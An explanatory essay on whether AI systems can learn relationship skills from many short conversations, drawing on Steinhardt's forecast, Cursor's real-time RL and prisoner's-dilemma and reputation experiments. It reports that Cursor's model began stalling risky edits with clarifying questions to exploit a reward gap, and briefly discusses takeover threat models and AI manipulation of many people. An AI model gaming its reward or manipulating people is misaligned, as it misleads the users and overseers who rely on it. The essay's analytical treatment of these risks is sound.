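# Whether AI can learn relationship-building from brief conversations with many people

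## What it would mean to learn relationships from brief conversations

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT talk with hundreds of millions of people, mostly in short conversations. But people learn to build relationships over years with the same friends, relatives and colleagues. Whether an AI system could learn this skill from a huge number of brief conversations is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as the skill.

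"Learning relationships" covers both a general skill, which may carry over from one person to the next, and a shared history with one person, which both people have to live through. A chatbot that has talked once with each of a million people has had a million first meetings. A person would need 34 a day for eighty years to match it. You and a colleague of ten years had only one first meeting, but since then she has covered for you when you missed a deadline, you have returned the favour, and she has learned which of your objections are serious. If she moved to another firm, she could still use some of what she has learned, such as when to press a point or how to apologise. The rest concerns you and would be no use to her with anyone else.

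### Terms

Everyday speech blurs the differences between trust, rapport and reputation. *Trust* is willingness to rely on another party when it could let you down. It can be too high or too low, and *calibrated trust* matches how reliable the other party is. *Rapport* is the felt ease, mutual attention and coordination between two parties as they interact. Two strangers on a train can have rapport without trusting each other to watch their luggage. *Reputation* is what people expect of a party because of its dealings with others, which is why a patient may trust a surgeon on the day they meet.

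A *session* is one conversation. A *relationship* is a series of sessions between the same two parties in which earlier sessions affect later ones. Someone who buys a newspaper at the same kiosk every day for ten years has had about 3,600 sessions but no relationship if neither buyer nor seller ever acts differently because of earlier visits. The *relationship state* is whatever past sessions have left behind that affects the next one, such as a buyer's current trust in the seller.

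An AI system can store what it has learned in two places. One is the model's *weights*, the numbers that govern how strongly each unit in the network influences others. Training sets the weights, and all copies of the model share them, so a lesson stored there reaches every user. The other is *cross-session memory*, stored information about one user that the system can read in later sessions. It applies only to that user and doesn't change the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likens a chatbot with such a memory to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself instead. The colleague's two kinds of knowledge match these two places fairly well, though a person keeps both kinds in one head, while a chatbot's developer has to decide where each item goes.

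### A million conversations at once

The case for learning from many brief conversations relies on an ability no human learner has. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) forecast the abilities of a hypothetical 2030 language model, including how fast it could learn. He credits the argument about learning speed to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

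A developer can run many copies of one model at the same time, each talking to a different person, and compute a small adjustment to the weights from each conversation. A central server averages the adjustments and applies the result to every copy, so each copy also benefits from the other copies' conversations. Humans can't combine what they learn this way, because they can pass on a lesson only by describing or demonstrating it. According to Steinhardt, the averaging need not lose much efficiency, because developers routinely train on batches in the millions and, in theory, the loss is small below a certain batch size.

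The total amount of learning depends on the number of copies, which Steinhardt puts at about a million. His first estimate is based on computing power. He expects the computation that trains the 2030 model to be enough to run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. If the training run takes less than 1.2 years, the developer must own enough chips to run 1.5 million copies at once. His second estimate is based on demand. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023, and Steinhardt assumes that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, or about 50,000 person-days of text a day in total. At twenty times that usage, or about 250 million daily users, the daily total would be a million person-days.

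A million copies learning at human speed for a day would gain a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds down to 2,500. He also says that a deployed chatbot that learned from each of its conversations could observe more about human nature in an hour than a person does in a lifetime, since a million copies would together gain a million hours of experience, or 114 years.

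This was a forecast, and Steinhardt warned that it might be wrong. His assumption about users looks sound so far, and perhaps too cautious. OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and ChatGPT alone had close to a billion a week, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). Steinhardt's threshold was for daily users, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users on a given day would be enough to meet it. The volume of text suggests the same. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 380 words a minute, which Steinhardt takes as the speed of human thought,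 a million person-days is about 550 billion words. If every message got one reply, replies averaging 220 words would have reached that total in a day, five years early.

Person-days are a questionable measure of this experience, though. Steinhardt's figure counts the words that the model writes, while the evidence about human nature is in what people write back, which may be only a line or two. A person who lived for 2,500 years would also see children grow up and friendships fail, whereas a million copies of a model working for one day would each cover only a day of people's lives. The copies have *parallel experience*, which consists of many interactions with different people at the same time, pooled into one model. *Serial experience* consists of interactions that follow one another, so that later ones show the effects of earlier ones. One reader of Steinhardt's post also objected that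 a human learner looks for the gaps in what she knows, whereas a chatbot gets whatever questions its users bring, and they tend to bring the ones they expect it to answer well.

### What happens to the weights after release

Chatbots now have as many conversations as Steinhardt imagined, but for the most part they don't update from them. A leading model's weights stay frozen after release, as Transformer explains, so a user who tells the chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them. One reason is that new training tends to overwrite what a network learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another is that hostile users could teach a constantly updating model to be racist. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, adds in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that customers rely on a model behaving consistently from day to day, and that a model that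 kept learning might behave differently for different users.

Several researchers consider it wasteful to keep the weights frozen. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, complains in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to serve users, with almost no improvement to the model as a result. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that developers currently discard the experience models gain in deployment, and proposes a method for learning from it. It also names two practical obstacles. The company's servers usually cannot reach the setting in which the user is working, and real conversations rarely supply a *reward signal*, the score that training pushes a model to increase, because people just reply in words or close the window.

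At least one company, the programming-software maker Cursor, has built something close to Steinhardt's loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of paying users. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, checks the new version against a set of tests and releases it. In a trial comparing versions on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

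So a developer can update a model's weights from mass use, several times a day, and get measurable gains. But the rewards limit what the model can learn. Composer's rewards come from users' reactions, which mostly arrive within an hour of an edit because the interactions are short. A programmer who slowly stops relying on the tool over six months gives no sign of it in any one hour. The rewards also had a gap at one stage. Composer received no penalty for code it never wrote, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and Cursor had to change the reward to stop it. Jackson and colleagues say that the person is the hardest part of the job to simulate, much harder than the computer, and that this is their main reason for training on real users.

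An AI that learns from conversations must also decide whom each lesson applies to. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to drop the pleasantries. The request might reflect what people prefer in general, what people prefer at work, or what this one person wants on a bad morning. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as the central problem of learning from users, because a single message may support several changes that hold under different conditions, or no lasting change. Training the lesson into the weights without its conditions will make the chatbot curt with strangers, while keeping it only in the conversation means losing it when the conversation ends.

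### Payoffs that come late

Even if developers solved all of this and every chatbot learned from every conversation, timing would still be a problem. Much of what makes a relationship worth having comes late and depends on what the same two people did before. A colleague who admits a mistake in March may look worse that week but be the one you turn to in November, and a million other conversations held in March would not show that outcome.

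Steinhardt accepts a limit of this kind. He expects his 2030 model to have the most effect on tasks that suit its strengths, that need either no outside data or only data that people can collect easily and quickly, and that split into parts with reliable results or clear feedback. Mathematics meets all these conditions. He also applies the parallel-learning argument to manipulation. He argues that con artists are good at tricking people because they have practised on hundreds of victims, and that a chatbot could practise on vastly more. The analogy works for manipulation, but a con artist needs each victim's trust only until the money changes hands and loses little if the victim never trusts him again, so his kind of practice is a poor guide to keeping a business partner for a decade.

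Patel argues that the difficulty is more general, because current training works best where a developer can run thousands of attempts from the same starting point and see which one did better. This is possible for a software task but not for winning an election or building a company, where the result may take months or years and nobody can rerun the campaign with one speech changed. He says it is an empirical question whether skill from short, repeatable tasks will carry over to long ones anyway.

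The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman made a related argument in a 2022 essay. The essay is about loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems pursue long-term goals of their own and overpower humanity, and it says little about relationships. They distinguish work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies whose worth shows only after years, such as those of a company head or a politician. They expect AI to excel at the first and to have a much smaller advantage, if any, at the second. They also find it plausible that AI would be much better at playing chess than at teaching kindergarten.

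Two of their reasons bear on learning from brief conversations, and one of these concerns feedback. A system might take a series of *H* steps and receive a reward only at the end. If each step carries a chance *p* of a mistake that ruins everything after it, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − *p*)^*H*, which shrinks exponentially as *H* grows. With *p* at 5 per cent, the system reaches the reward about 60 per cent of the time in a ten-step task and about 0.6 per cent of the time in a hundred-step task, so it would learn almost nothing from most long attempts. Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and that such a system will by default do well on each task separately, without sacrificing one for the sake of the next. If they are right, training that scores each conversation on its own gives a chatbot no particular incentive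 to accept an awkward conversation today for the sake of trust next year.

The formula probably overstates the problem for relationships. People give each other signs, such as a returned call or a shared secret, and a learner who can read them doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Few mistakes ruin a relationship, also, because friends forgive. The harder problem is that early signs may mislead, since charm and reliability can look much alike in the first week.

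The second reason is that the far future is hard for anyone to predict. Barak and Edelman argue that beyond some horizon, even a very capable forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra intelligence helps little. They are sceptical about "social manipulation" on similar grounds, noting that an adult's much greater intelligence helps little in getting a toy from a child or a bone from a dog. A reader replied that people are still far better than other dogs at getting a bone from a dog, and that some people are much better persuaders than others because they have learned techniques. That seems fair. The argument about prediction also has an implication that Barak and Edelman do not pursue. If simple rules, such as keeping promises and owning up early, do about as well as anything over ten years, then an AI system without long experience could still be roughly as good at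 long relationships as people are, though it would have trouble becoming much better.

### Three claims

The disagreement is easier to judge once it is split up, because "AI can learn to build relationships" could mean any of the following.

**AI can learn to make a good first impression.** Steinhardt's argument fully applies here. Each new user is another trial, and the feedback comes within the session, so a million first meetings are the right data for learning this skill.

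**AI can learn how relationships develop.** This means learning how trust usually grows, what damages it and what repairs it, and how the right thing to say in the first week differs from the right thing to say in the second year. This is still a general skill that could be stored in the weights all copies share, but learning it requires serial experience or a good substitute. People's stories, letters and memoirs about their own long relationships might be a good substitute, and models have already trained on a great deal of such writing.

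**AI can have a relationship with a particular person.** This requires repeated sessions with that person and a way to carry the state of the relationship from one session to the next. No amount of data about other people can replace these. Skill at relationships isn't strictly necessary, since many people with no gift for friendship have old friends. It also isn't enough, since a marriage counsellor may understand couples very well and still be a stranger to the pair who have just sat down.

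Which of these claims is true matters to arguments about AI catastrophe, some of which assume that an AI system could become broadly competent in the real world, including at winning people's cooperation, without long training there. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the powers a superintelligent system might develop, and Barak and Edelman note that a plan to take over the world might involve founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. Such projects need people who keep cooperating for months or years, despite setbacks and second thoughts. If AI systems can learn to sustain that cooperation only through long practice with real people, the practice would slow them down, and their early failures would give others a chance to notice. If the skill carries over from brief conversations or from books,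 there may be no such warning. A dangerous plan might also not need lasting relationships, since a system that talks with a billion people could look for the few who will do what it asks on the first day.

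## What people learn about cooperation from many short partnerships

Economists have studied a simple version of this problem in people. In a typical experiment, a student plays a game for money with a stranger for a minute or two, then starts again with someone else, dozens of times in an hour. If her experience with earlier partners changes how she treats the next one, she has learned something general about partnerships from short ones alone.

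### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. For example, two colleagues might promise to check each other's reports. Each wants the other to read carefully but would rather skim. Skimming saves each of them time whatever the other does, but if both skim, both end up worse off than if both had read carefully.

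To compare games with different stakes, economists rescale the payoffs so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + *g*, where *g* is the extra gain from cheating, and the cooperator gets −*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the loss from trusting a cheat.

| Your payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −*ℓ* |
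| You defect | 1 + *g* | 0 |

If the two play only once, defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does. Repetition can change this, because a player who defects now may face a partner who defects next time. In the repeated game, a computer decides at random after each round whether the same two people play another. The chance that they do is the *continuation probability*, δ, and both players know it. They play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two when δ is 1/2 and four when δ is 3/4, but they never know during a round whether it is the last.

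The harshest threat a partner can make is to cooperate until you defect once and then defect for good, a strategy that game theorists call Grim. If you keep cooperating with a Grim partner, you get 1 in the first round, 1 in the second if there is one (which has probability δ), 1 in the third (probability δ²) and so on. The expected total is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). If you defect at once, you get 1 + *g* and then nothing, because from then on both of you defect. So cooperating is at least as good when

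1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + *g*, which is the same as δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*).

Players who care only about their own payoffs must expect at least 1 + *g* rounds together for cooperation to last. If they expect fewer, no threat is strong enough to sustain it. If they expect more, cooperation can last, but so can mutual defection, because nobody gains by cooperating with someone who always defects.

The loss *ℓ* doesn't appear in this condition, which assumes that you are sure of your partner. With a stranger you can't be. Suppose she is equally likely to play Grim or to defect in every round. If you play Grim yourself, you earn 1/(1 − δ) with a Grim partner and −*ℓ* with a defector, since you lose once and then defect too. If you always defect, you earn 1 + *g* or 0. Playing Grim has the higher average when

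1/(1 − δ) − *ℓ* ≥ 1 + *g*, which is the same as δ ≥ (*g* + *ℓ*)/(1 + *g* + *ℓ*).

Economists then call cooperation *risk dominant*. It is the safer bet for someone who has no idea which kind of partner she has got.

### Up to 77 games in fifty minutes

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether people learn to cooperate when these conditions hold. In one version of their game, a player got 50 points for defecting on a cooperator, 32 if both cooperated, 25 if both defected and 12 for cooperating with a defector. Rescaling these payoffs by subtracting 25 from each and dividing by 7, the difference between 32 and 25, makes *g* 18/7, or about 2.57, and *ℓ* 13/7, or about 1.86. Cooperation can last if δ is at least 2.57/3.57, or 0.72, and is the safer choice if δ is at least 4.43/5.43, or 0.82. A 75 per cent chance of another round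 falls between these thresholds, so a player has good reason to cooperate only if she trusts her partner to do the same.

The experiment had six versions. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48 points, and δ was 1/2 or 3/4. The 266 New York University undergraduates each played one version in a group of 12 to 20 people for about fifty minutes and earned $26 on average. Whenever a game ended, the computer anonymously paired each student with a random member of the group. Games lasted 1.96 rounds on average when δ was 1/2 and 4.42 rounds when it was 3/4, so each student played between 23 and 77 games. In groups this small, students must have met some partners more than once without knowing it.

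The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the opening round, in their first game and on average over all their games.

| Points for mutual cooperation | δ | Can cooperation last? | Is it the safer bet? | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | No | No | 34% | 10% |
| 40 | 1/2 | Yes | No | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 39% |
| 32 | 3/4 | Yes | No | 34% | 26% |
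| 40 | 3/4 | Yes | Yes | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 85% |

In their first game, the students hardly responded to δ. When mutual cooperation paid 32 or 48 points, about as many cooperated at either value of δ. When it paid 40, fewer cooperated in the games with the higher δ, which were likely to last longer, though that difference may be due to chance. Over all games, students cooperated much more when δ was higher, at every payoff.

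The averages understate the change because they include the early games. Dal Bó and Fréchette also compared games that began within a student's first ten rounds of play with games that began in rounds 111 to 120. Where cooperation could not last, it fell from 29 to 5.5 per cent. Where it could last but was not the safer choice, it fell from 31 to 22 per cent. It rose only where it was also the safer choice, from 47 to 71 per cent. So practice with many partners made the students more responsive to what cooperation was worth, rather than more cooperative in general.

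Even where cooperation was the safer choice, it declined from the first game to the last in three of the nine groups that played under those conditions. Cooperation did particularly badly in the version with 48 points and a δ of 1/2, possibly because it required more confidence in a stranger. A student playing that version had to think her partner at least 38 per cent likely to cooperate before it made sense to cooperate herself, compared with only 16 per cent in the version with 48 points and a δ of 3/4. All three groups that played with a δ of 3/4 and 48 points reached high levels of cooperation. When Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to the students' choices and simulated much longer play, cooperation came close to 100 per cent in that version and stayed around 40 per cent in the one with a δ of 1/2.

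### How experience changed the value of a future

One experiment at one university might be a fluke. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled the raw data from 15 experimental papers, including their own, covering 2,415 players and 157,170 choices. They asked, among other things, why the first experiments with random endings had been discouraging. When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised δ from 0.105 to 0.895 in 1978, first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. But their players had one game at each value of δ, against a programmed opponent, so they had little chance to learn.

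From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how people with more practice would have played with the payoffs of 1978:

| Predicted first-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.895 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 62% | about 13 points |
| Seventh game | 30% | 69% | 39 points |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 81% | 61 points |

These are regression estimates, and those for the fifteenth game use data from fewer than half of the players, because many of the experiments ended earlier. But the pattern is strong, and it is already clear by the seventh game, when almost all the players remain. The difference grew more because people gave up on cooperation when the future was short (29 points) than because people took it up when the future was long (19 points).

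The players seem to have learned by playing how much future rounds with a partner were worth, not simply how many to expect. In an earlier experiment by Dal Bó, 71 per cent of the players could state the exact expected number of rounds when δ was 1/2, and 56 per cent could when it was 3/4.

Part of what players learned was about other people. In the pooled data, a player whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, who was usually someone else. A player who had just played fifteen rounds with one partner was also about six points more likely to cooperate with the next than a player who had just played five. Neither is evidence about the new partner in particular, but a cooperative partner is some evidence about the group. Players may therefore have learned a general lesson about the prospect of future rounds, a local one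 about the people in the room, or both. An AI system's users change from month to month, so only the general lesson would be safe to apply to new ones.

It is less clear how much of the students' behavior changed with experience. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used data on 2,612 people in 161 laboratory groups to test a very simple model, in which experience affects only the opening move with a new partner. A player becomes more likely to repeat an opening that has earned her a good payoff. After that, she follows a fixed habit. If both players cooperated in the last round, she will probably cooperate again; if both defected, she will probably defect again; and if they did different things, she cooperates about a third of the time. In groups it had not been fitted to, the model predicted cooperation at least as well as more complicated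 methods did. Letting the simulated players also learn how to behave in later rounds did not noticeably improve its predictions.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder say that real behaviour is much more complicated than this. Still, if people mostly learned how to open a game, the experiments are better evidence that brief partnerships teach people whether to begin cooperating than that they teach people how to maintain a partnership. A player who has fallen out with her partner over one defection needs the second skill, and a game that usually ends within a few rounds may give her little practice in it.

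Experience can also mislead players in the model. A simulated player who meets several defectors early on stops cooperating, so she no longer finds out how a more patient opening would have gone. Players with the same learning rule can therefore end up behaving very differently. Where δ was only moderately favourable to cooperation, 90 per cent of groups had cooperation rates anywhere between 0 and 79 per cent, even after 10,000 simulated games. A developer who pooled the experience of a million copies of an AI model would be less exposed to one run of bad luck, as long as some copies kept trying to cooperate.

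### The same partner or a new one each round

All of this learning took place in games where a partner might come back for another round. In the pooled data on one-shot games, where people play a single round with each stranger, cooperation instead falls from the start as players gain experience.

In *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel describe a 1993 experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller. Some people played 200 single rounds with changing strangers, while others played twenty games of ten rounds, each with one partner. Everyone made 200 choices, so both groups had the same amount of practice. By the end, fewer than 30 per cent of the people who kept changing partners cooperated, while more than 60 per cent of those with a steady partner opened a game by cooperating. The experiment was small, but later, larger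 ones had similar results.

People might cooperate whenever they expect to keep playing, no matter who their partner is. Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested this in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*. Every game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round. In some groups, players kept the same partner until the game ended. In others, they got a new, anonymous partner after every round, so they could expect just as many rounds but not with the same person. Both *g* and *ℓ* were 1, which puts the thresholds for a fixed pair at 1/2 and 2/3, well below the 0.9 chance of continuing.

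Cooperation was possible in theory even among the people who kept changing partners. The economist Michihiro Kandori had shown that a defection can spread through a small group. Each victim defects on their next partner, until someone defects on the person who started it. Fear of this could keep everyone cooperating. Duffy and Ochs chose payoffs and group sizes, of 6 or 14 people, for which that fear should have been enough to sustain cooperation.

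In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, players in fixed pairs and players with changing partners began in much the same way. With experience, those in fixed pairs came to cooperate routinely, while those with changing partners came to defect, although some kept trying to get the others to cooperate. Showing players some information about their partner's past made little difference. When a cooperative group was moved from fixed to changing partners, its cooperation broke down immediately, and when an uncooperative group was moved the other way, it soon learned to cooperate. What players had learned in one setting did not stop them from adapting to the next.

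The results suggest that the number of people an AI system meets is a poor measure of what it could learn about cooperation. A chatbot that talks once with each of a million people is like the players who kept changing partners. If it learned only from what paid off in each meeting, more meetings could make it worse at treating people as lasting partners. A hundred thousand people who each came back ten times would be a better source, with the same number of conversations.

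This reading treats each round of the game as a session. Each round could also be treated as a single exchange within a conversation, which makes the whole conversation one short partnership. On that reading, even a million first meetings include many repeated dealings. For example, a user who catches a mistake in the third reply may be more guarded in the fourth. An AI system could learn something from these exchanges about how people respond to a partner's conduct over a few minutes. A game that lasts only a minute or two can't show whether people respond the same way over a few months.

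### When everyone knows which round is last

In the repeated games described so far, the players did not know when a game would end. If they do know, then in theory selfish players who expect each other to reason well should never cooperate. In the last round, defecting can't hurt future cooperation, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they also defect in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

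People don't start out playing this way, but they learn part of it. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play 20 or 30 games of known length, either four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. In the eight-round game with the milder temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 per cent over the thirty games, while last-round cooperation dwindled. Cooperation fell away after about six rounds in early games and after four or five in later ones.

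The students had gradually settled on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player using one cooperates until her partner defects or she reaches a round she picked in advance, then defects for the rest of the game. If she expects her partner to switch to defecting in round seven, her best reply is to switch in round six, and if he expects that, his is to switch in round five. Players thus come to follow the theoretical argument one round at a time, while cooperation early in the game keeps improving because they have stopped defecting at random.

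Cooperation may never unravel completely. In the longest experiment that Embrey and colleagues review, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. With experience, the first defection came earlier in the game, but partial cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this cost them money.

### Training episodes that always end

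In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding what it does. The training is divided into episodes. In each one, the model makes a single scored attempt at a task, then starts afresh on another. For a chatbot, an episode is often one conversation. Since every episode ends, one might conclude that this training must teach a model to exploit people.

In the experiments, the students' games with random endings usually lasted only a few rounds, but cooperation still grew where conditions favoured it. Cooperation suffered when players could tell which round would be the last or would not meet the same partner again. A training conversation that may stop after any message is closer to the games with random endings, and a model could learn from it to treat a user well for as long as the conversation might continue. If every training conversation stops after, say, eight messages,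 the eighth message is a known last round.

A more serious problem arises between conversations. If training scores each conversation on its own, as Barak and Edelman expect, δ is effectively zero from one session to the next, even for a user who comes back every day. If she discovers tomorrow that the model invented a reference, its score doesn't change. Such training could produce a model that is considerate during a conversation but careless about anything the user notices afterwards.

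A developer might fix this by joining several sessions with the same person, or the same simulated person, into one episode with a random ending. The thresholds show roughly how many sessions would be needed. If *g* and *ℓ* were both 1, as in Duffy and Ochs's game, cooperation could last once the expected number of sessions reached two, and it would be the safer choice from three. With the steeper temptation in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 32-point game, those thresholds rise to about 3.6 and 5.4. Nobody knows what *g* and *ℓ* are for a chatbot and its user, but the calculation suggests that episodes might not have to be very long to change which behavior earns the most reward.

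The students' payoffs came from a game that made cheating profitable, but a model's developer chooses what to reward. A developer who can detect an invented reference can penalise it in the last message of a conversation as easily as in the first. The worry about endings therefore applies mainly to conduct that a grader cannot judge at the time and that only the user's later experience would reveal.

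### What the laboratory leaves out

The students had unusually good conditions for learning because each of them saw, after every round, what her partner had done and what it had earned her. People who deal with a chatbot or a colleague often find out late, or never, whether the other party let them down. Two experiments that these researchers review suggest that clear feedback matters. When Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth added chance to the payoffs without changing their average, players learned more slowly. When Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette let players see only a noisy signal of what had happened, players cooperated less when the signal was noisier.

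The students also knew the payoffs and the exact chance of another round, whereas a chatbot has to guess whether a user will return, and the chance varies between users. The students had only two actions, both with fixed meanings, but in a friendship it is often unclear what would count as cooperating. A blunt remark about someone's business plan might be a betrayal or a favour, and learning to tell which is a large part of the skill. The game did not require that skill, and simple strategies were enough to play it. Always defecting, Grim, and tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move) together accounted for most of the play in most of the experiments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey reports estimates.

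Finally, the partners were anonymous and, in most of these games, could not talk to each other, so they had no way to build rapport. Even the longest game in the pooled data, at 69 rounds, fitted into a single visit to the laboratory. The evidence in the survey also suggests that players cooperated mainly for strategic reasons. When they could choose differently in the last round, they cooperated less in it, and people who were generous when dividing money with a stranger were no more likely than others to cooperate in games where cooperation could last. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about when people will rely on someone who has a reason to behave well, but very little about how they come to rely on someone they like.

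## How one AI system earns a reputation with millions of users

In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, people who changed partners after every round came to defect, since they were unlikely to meet the same partner in the next round. A restaurant in a tourist town serves most of its customers only once, but it may still cook well for them because they write reviews. An AI system that talks with each user once could have a similar reason to treat people well if users can find out how it treated others.

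### One long-run player and many short-run partners

Economists study this with a model in which one *long-run player*, such as a firm, meets a series of *short-run players*, such as customers. Each customer plays once, cares only about that transaction and sees everything the firm has done before. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) give the example of a firm choosing how much effort to make. The payoffs in that example would also fit a developer who can run a careful chatbot or a cheaper, careless one, and users who can rely on an answer or check it themselves.

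| Payoffs (developer, user) | User relies on the answer | User checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful chatbot | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Careless chatbot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The developer gets one point more from a careless chatbot than from a careful one, whatever the user does. A user who thinks the chatbot is careful with probability *p* expects 3*p* from relying on it and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from checking, so she relies on it only if *p* is at least 1/2. If there were only one user, the developer would choose carelessness, the user would check, and each would get 1, although they would both do better with a careful chatbot and a trusting user.

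If everyone expects carelessness, the theory so far gives the thousandth user no more reason than the first to expect care, even if the chatbot has been careful 999 times. This changes if users are slightly unsure what kind of developer they face, and give some small probability, μ, to one who is careful every time, perhaps on principle.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that a sufficiently patient long-run player earns nearly as much as if it could commit itself to any way of acting it chose. Its partners need only think there is some chance, however small, that it will always act in the way it would most like to commit to. This is true in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own.

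### Why only a few users can hold back

The proof, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, sets out in lecture notes, counts how many users can hold back. Suppose the chatbot is careful with every user. Let μₜ be the probability that user number *t* gives to the always-careful kind of developer, and *p*ₜ the probability she gives to careful treatment this time, from either kind. The always-careful kind is certain to treat her carefully. So once the next user sees that it happened, Bayes' rule gives

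μₜ₊₁ = μₜ / *p*ₜ.

Since *p*ₜ is never more than 1, the reputation μₜ never falls. Now suppose that users cooperate only if they think careful treatment at least π likely. Whenever a user holds back, *p*ₜ must be below π, so the reputation rises by a factor of more than 1/π. After *n* such users it has grown from μ to at least μ/πⁿ. A probability can't exceed 1, so

μ/πⁿ ≤ 1, which is the same as *n* ≤ ln μ / ln π.

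If μ is 0.01 and π is 0.5, as in the table, the limit is 4.61/0.69, or about 6.6, so at most six users can hold back. Each of them at least doubles the reputation, so six would raise it from 1 per cent to at least 64 per cent, and a seventh would take it past 100. These users need not be the first six, or come one after another.

At worst, a developer who is always careful gets nothing from six users and 2 points from each of the others. With twelve users, that guarantees 12 points, the same as being careless with twelve users who all check. With a thousand users, it guarantees 1,988 points instead of 1,000. Initial suspicion makes little difference, because a prior of one in a million raises the maximum number of users who hold back only from six to 19. Higher stakes matter more, because up to 458 users could hold back if they must be 99 per cent sure before they rely on an answer, as they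 might want to be about a drug dose. That is still very few for a chatbot with millions of users.

A developer can profit from its model's good conduct even if no user will ever return, a situation in which a fixed pair of players would not cooperate. But the model's training has to take later users into account, for example by penalising an invented reference even when the user who received it will never return.

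The theorem implies that the developer would do well by always being careful, but not that it will always be careful, because it may find a strategy that works even better. The theorem also assumes that users reason correctly from everything they see, but in Duffy and Ochs's experiment, information about a partner's past made little difference.

### What later users can see

The assumption that each user sees all earlier play fits chatbots worst, because chatbot conversations are private and most users hear about only a few of them.

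Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, modelled word of mouth that fades. A customer hears about the most recent transaction with probability λ, the one before it with probability λ², and so on, so each transaction reaches an average of λ + λ² + … = λ/(1 − λ) later customers. If that average is below about a half, a long-run player who has a best action in the short run takes it, as though reputation did not exist. In the table above, that action is carelessness. An AI system could reach an average of a half even if nearly all its conversations stay private. Sperisen says that the result also covers public forums, where many people see the same message, and one conversation in two million would be enough if a million later users read about it, as can happen with an embarrassing screenshot.

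Users can more easily see how many other people use a chatbot. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, studied buyers who see every earlier buyer's choice but only a limited number of the seller's own actions. He found equilibria in which distrust lasts so long that building a reputation is worth nothing, even to a very patient seller. A patient seller will work hard for even a small chance of winning over the next buyer, so buyers' choices need to respond only slightly to good conduct to motivate the seller, and later buyers learn little from those choices. Letting buyers see a somewhat longer record does not solve the problem. In the buyer and seller games Pei studied, inspecting a small random share of products and giving the good ones a certificate that nobody can forge does solve it. Telling buyers only which of the inspected products were bad does not. A good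 result in an independent evaluation is probably the closest thing to such a certificate for chatbots, while press reports of failures are more like the notices about bad products.

Partial records are sometimes enough, however. In Pei (2022), *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, buyers see only how often the seller made an effort in its last *K* transactions, not in what order, and they don't see other buyers' choices. A patient seller can then secure the full value of a good reputation even if *K* is 1, provided that effort costs it less with a trusting buyer than with a distrustful one. (In the table above, it costs one point either way, which just misses the condition.)

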